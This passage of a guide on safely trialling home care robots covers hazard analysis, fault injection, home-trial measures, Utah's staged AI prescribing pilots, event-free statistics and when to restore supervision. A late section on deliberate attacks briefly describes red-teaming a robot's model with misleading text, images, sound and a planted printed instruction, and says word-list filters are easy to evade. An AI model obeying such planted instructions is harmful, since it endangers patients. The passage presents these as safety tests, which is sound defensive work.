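| Supervised home trial | Harm, alerts, overrides, stops, caregiver work, independence, sense of agency | Serious harm, a failed stop or a missed urgent alert | The patient, anyone in the home or the clinician |
| Reduced supervision | The same, plus how quickly staff respond | Any event on an agreed list of triggers | The same people, plus whoever monitors all the homes |

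Anyone should be able to stop a trial without permission or a reason. Both the patient and a named clinician who doesn't work for the robot's maker should have to agree before it restarts.

### Before the robot reaches a patient

The 15 mealtime problems that Nanavati and colleagues listed with Tyler Schrenk are a good starting point for a hazard analysis. The list groups them by whether they involve the user, the robot or the surroundings. For example, a user may take only part of a bite, the robot may hit an object, or noise may stop voice control from working. A provider can add hazards from its own patients' homes, such as a cat that jumps on the table.

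For each hazard, the provider also has to ask what happens after a mistake. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a good success rate is not enough to earn a clinical robot more freedom. People must also be able to detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and keep the consequences within bounds. If a robot that repositions patients fails these criteria, they argue, the hospital should restrict the task, redesign it or refuse to authorize it. For example, a patient with no feeling in her arm may not notice that the robot has trapped it under her, so a stop button is little use unless someone or something else detects the problem.

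Next, intended users should try the controls in the positions they will use at home. An average success rate can hide a serious failure. If 15 people each try to stop the arm ten times and 140 of the 150 attempts work, the success rate is 93%, but all ten failures may come from one woman who cannot reach the button in bed. She should not start a home trial until she has a control she can use.

Testers then cause faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. They might cover the camera, disconnect the force sensor, delay a message or let the battery run down while the arm approaches a dummy. They should also combine faults, because a storm can cut the power and the internet at once. They should test how staff respond, too, by triggering an alarm at three in the morning without warning the night shift.

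Simulation lets testers try more situations than they could stage by hand. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Mathias Unberath uses digital replicas to test how a robot handles unfamiliar situations before it enters a physical operating room. Testers could use a simulated home to vary the lighting and the patient's posture thousands of times. The simulation would still omit anything its designers had not thought to model, such as how a noodle hangs off a fork, so physical tests have to follow.

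### What to measure at home

During the first home trial, someone who can stop the robot and help the patient should be within reach. The provider also needs a record of an ordinary week before the robot arrives, or it will have nothing to compare the results with.

| Measure | How to count it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injuries, choking, wrong doses and near misses, per meal or dose | Counting only what the robot logged |
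| Missed alerts | Problems in a caregiver's diary or on video that raised no alert | Looking for them in the alert log, which cannot contain them |
| False alerts | Alerts with no problem behind them, per home per day | Leaving out alerts that staff dismissed |
| Patient overrides | Times the patient stopped or corrected an unwanted action, out of all unwanted actions | Reporting only the total |
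| Successful stops | Stops that worked, out of all attempts | Counting only the presses that the robot registered |
| Caregiver work | Minutes spent on setup, cleaning, alarms and the task itself | Counting only the task |
| Independence | Tasks the patient finished without help, out of those she wanted to do | Including tasks she never asked for |
| Sense of agency | Her answers about a specific recent meal | Asking in front of the relative who bought the robot |

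The provider should set the failure thresholds before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend. It should also keep the measures separate, because saving an hour of caregiver time does not make up for a failed stop button. Video is the best way to find missed alerts, but it is intrusive. Filming only the meals in the trial and deleting the recordings after review would be a fair compromise, if the patient agrees.

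### When patients override the robot less often

The override rate may fall because the robot has improved. It may also fall because the patient has given up correcting the robot or can no longer reach the control.

Suppose a feeding arm makes 50 unwanted movements in its first month and the patient stops 40 of them. Two months later she stops only 16. The number of unwanted movements helps explain the change, as does a simple test in which a caregiver asks her to stop the arm ten times.

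| Unwanted movements in month three | Overrides | Share overridden | Stops on request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 10 of 10 | The arm works better |
| 50 | 16 | 32% | 10 of 10 | The patient no longer bothers |
| 50 | 16 | 32% | 5 of 10 | The control is hard to reach or use |

In the second case, somebody has to ask her why. She may have decided that a slightly crooked approach isn't worth a press, which is her choice. Or she may believe that pressing changes nothing, and the provider should treat that as a failure even if nobody is hurt. In the third case, the cause may be as simple as a new wheelchair cushion.

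Only the patient knows which movements she did not want, so a reviewer has to go through some of the recordings with her. The provider should also check how often she uses the robot, because a patient who has gone back to being fed by hand at most meals will rarely override it.

### Utah's staged pilot

On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The state has published its conditions for reducing supervision, which makes the pilot a useful model for care robots even though it doesn't involve one. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photos of their face, receive a recommendation and check in weekly. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch.

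The adviser, Zaid Fadul, also described how supervision loosens. For the first 100 patients, physicians review the AI's recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, they review it after the AI has issued the prescription, and oversight then becomes less rigorous. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that two physicians must independently approve each early prescription. To move to the next stage, the system must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient or severe acne. Physicians then review its decisions weekly, and the final stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

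The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with the company, is a good model for a care provider. It lasts 12 months and covers only the uses in the company's approved proposal, which the agreement incorporates as Schedule B along with its safety protocol. All parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical or medical harm, or imply that Utah endorses the product.

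The 95% benchmark is weaker than it sounds. A system that agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases could have a true agreement rate of only about 90%. The benchmark also counts every disagreement equally, whether it is about the strength of a cream or a drug that the patient should never have had. Automation bias can inflate the figure too, so physicians should decide some cases before they see the AI's answer.

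Results from an earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, leave much unanswered. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, but the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Grading disagreements by risk is more useful than counting them. The state did not yet have good evidence that patients benefited.

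Under Utah's original plan, as summarized by Healthesystems, physicians would approve renewals for the first 250 patients and review the next 1,000 afterward. The Utah Office of AI Policy now counts by group of medicines, and requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group before that group can advance. A robot should likewise earn trust one task at a time, since 250 successful trips to fetch a book don't show how it handles a fork.

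In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that nobody had consulted them before the launch. The law firm Hooper Lundy writes that the state declined, partly because licensed physicians were still overseeing the system. That was a reasonable defense of the first phase, but it does little to justify later ones. A care provider can avoid such a dispute by deciding, before a trial begins, who may suspend it.

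The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the staged approach itself. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" after the first cases. Some reduction in review is unavoidable if automation is to save time, but a small sample is a poor way to catch rare errors. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions a month and two are dangerous. A random 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can show whether common mistakes are increasing, but every rare emergency needs to trigger an alert.

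Utah's middle stage also suits acne better than most physical care. A patient can stop using the wrong cream if a doctor catches the mistake a week later, but reviewing a choking incident a week later is too late to help the patient. Reviewing a robot's work afterward is enough only when the review happens before the harm develops. For a feeding arm, a comparable step would be to move the supervisor from the patient's side to the next room.

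### The rule of three

Whatever the review method, the size of the trial limits what a clean record can prove. If the true risk of a serious event is *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a risk of 3%, the chance of 100 cases without an event is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A risk above 3% would make such a clean record even less likely, so statisticians call 3% the upper 95% bound. There is a shortcut for this calculation, known as the rule of three:

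upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without an event

The bound is about 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. The true risk may be far lower, but the trial alone cannot show that.

Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and how often the patient faces it. A 0.6% chance of a mild rash from an acne cream is minor. But if a robot feeds a woman three meals a day, a 0.6% risk of choking at each meal would mean six or seven incidents over the year's 1,095 meals. Five hundred uneventful meals therefore cannot justify leaving her to eat alone.

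The number of cases a provider needs grows quickly as the tolerable risk falls. The tolerances in this table are only illustrations.

| Event | Highest tolerable risk | Event-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brings the wrong book | 1 in 20 trips | 60 |
| The robot brings the wrong medicine box | 1 in 1,000 trips | 3,000 |
| The fork injures an eye | 1 in 100,000 meals | 300,000 |

Serving 300,000 meals would take 274 homes a full year at three meals a day. No provider will run such a trial before letting anyone use a feeding arm, so providers need other evidence about the worst harms. A blunt fork, a low speed and a tested force limit can make an eye injury unlikely. Providers can also count near misses, such as a fork passing within two centimeters of an eye, because they happen more often than injuries. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude in their paper on robot guardrails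 that robots cannot be tested exhaustively in open-ended settings, so monitoring and plans for recovery have to continue after the robot enters use.

The cases must also be independent, but meals in the same home are not. Suppose five homes each complete 100 meals without an accident. If the danger comes from something about the home, such as evening sun on the camera, the trial has tested five cases, not 500. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 45% of homes (the shortcut is too rough for such small numbers). The provider would learn more about this danger by adding homes than by adding meals.

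A maker can also get a clean record by luck if it repeats the test enough times. A robot with a 1% risk of an accident in each case has a 37% chance of getting through a run of 100 cases without one. If the maker restarts the count after each accident, it will probably succeed within a few attempts. Buyers should ask for the results of every run, including those that ended in an accident.

### What a software update does to the evidence

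A trial tests a particular version of the software. If an update changes how the robot finds a face, earlier meals are not evidence that the new version can find one safely. The provider should repeat the relevant fault tests and supervise feeding more closely again, but it need not do either for plant watering if the update does not affect that task.

Frequent software updates can limit how much safety evidence each version accumulates. A fleet of 100 robots collects about 3,000 robot-days in a month. Even if no serious events occur in that time, the upper bound on their rate is 0.1% per robot-day, or roughly one event per robot every three years. If the maker replaces the relevant software every month, no version will have stronger evidence of safety than this.

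Keeping safeguards outside the robot's main model, as Kim and colleagues recommend, also helps here because developers can then verify and update the safeguards independently. If an update leaves the force limiter unchanged, most of its earlier test results can still apply. Some may not, because a new model that moves the arm faster may cause harder impacts than those tests covered.

A robot that relies on a language model over the internet can start behaving differently without any update to the robot. The provider should ask the maker to keep the model version fixed and give notice before replacing it. The provider should also record the version beside each test result.

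### Deliberate attacks and the six-gate proposal

A trial built around accidents can miss deliberate misuse of the robot. Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, describes a proposal in *npj Health Systems* that gives this problem much more attention. The six-gate framework calls for safety checks throughout a robot's life and requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. It also recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to trick the robot's model with misleading text, images and sound. Filters should respond to the meaning of an input, because a list of forbidden words is easy to get around.

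These checks fit well into the fault tests. Testers could play a recording of a stranger ordering an opioid, or leave a printed instruction where the camera will read it. Utah does something similar for software. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants supply a demonstration that the state can red-team before it signs an agreement.

Liu and Liu's proposal complements the six-gate framework. The framework's security checks reduce the chance that someone will make the robot misbehave, while the proposal would limit each action according to how well people could recover if it still went wrong. A robot that resists every attack may still be unfit to turn a patient in bed without a caregiver nearby.

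Neither proposal has much practical evidence yet. Liu and Liu acknowledge that theirs needs empirical validation. Nandi reports that robots with substantial independent clinical roles are not in routine use, and that the clearest medical example so far operated on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Providers can draw good questions from both proposals, but passing the gates would not by itself show that a robot is safe at home.

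### When to restore supervision

Before reducing supervision, a provider should decide what would restore it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* requires companies to explain in their applications how they would return to an earlier phase if results worsen or patients come to harm. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event requires a report to the state within 24 hours, a pause in independent prescribing and a return to physician review of every case. A care robot should pause the task immediately, regardless of when the report is due.

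| Trigger | Where it applies | What happens | What must happen before supervision loosens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or a near miss that could have caused one | Every home with the same design or software | The task stops | Investigators find the cause, test the fix and repeat the supervised stage |
| A stop command fails, even without injury | That home at once, and others if the fault may be shared | The robot stops working | The control passes new tests with the patient |
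| An urgent alert does not reach anyone, or nobody answers in time | Every home that relies on the same service | A person checks each dose or meal | Surprise test alarms get a timely answer, day and night |
| The patient has a fall, a hospital stay, a new drug or new confusion | That patient | A clinician reassesses her | The clinician approves the task again |
| An update changes software the task relies on | Every updated robot | Closer supervision returns for that task | The new version passes its fault tests and a supervised period |
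| The patient's override rate changes sharply | That patient | Someone talks to her and tests her controls | They find the reason and correct any problem |

Staff must not have a reason to hide these events. Utah requires companies to treat handing a difficult case to a person as the system working correctly, and its Office of AI Policy writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. A home care service that rewards teams for having few alarms would encourage them to hide problems.

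Restoring supervision also requires staff. If 200 patients suddenly need someone beside them for three 45-minute meals a day, the service needs 450 staff-hours daily, or about 56 eight-hour shifts. Few services could supply that. The provider therefore needs a fallback for each patient, such as a relative who can help with feeding that evening, and it should not expand to more homes than it could support during a pause.

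### A checklist before accepting the robot

The provider should write a name and date beside each line. If it cannot confirm a line, the patient should keep the current level of supervision.

- The patient, or her authorized proxy, has agreed to the task, the supervision and the recording.
- A clinician has approved the task and its hard limits for this patient and set a date to review them.
- For every severe hazard, a person or safeguard can interrupt the robot in time.
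- The patient has stopped the robot from each chair and bed she will use, including when she was tired and, for feeding, with her mouth full.
- The robot reached a safe position in every fault test, including loss of power and network.
- Staff answered surprise test alarms on time, by day and by night.
- The home trial measured harm, missed and false alerts, overrides, stops, caregiver work, independence and sense of agency.
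- The provider has calculated the highest risk that its event-free record leaves open, and has other evidence against the worst harms.
- The results include every failed run and name the software version.
- The maker has promised notice before any update that could affect the task.
- Everyone in the home knows that they may stop the robot without giving a reason, and who may restart it.
- Someone can take over the task by hand today.
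- The patient has said in private that she wants to continue.
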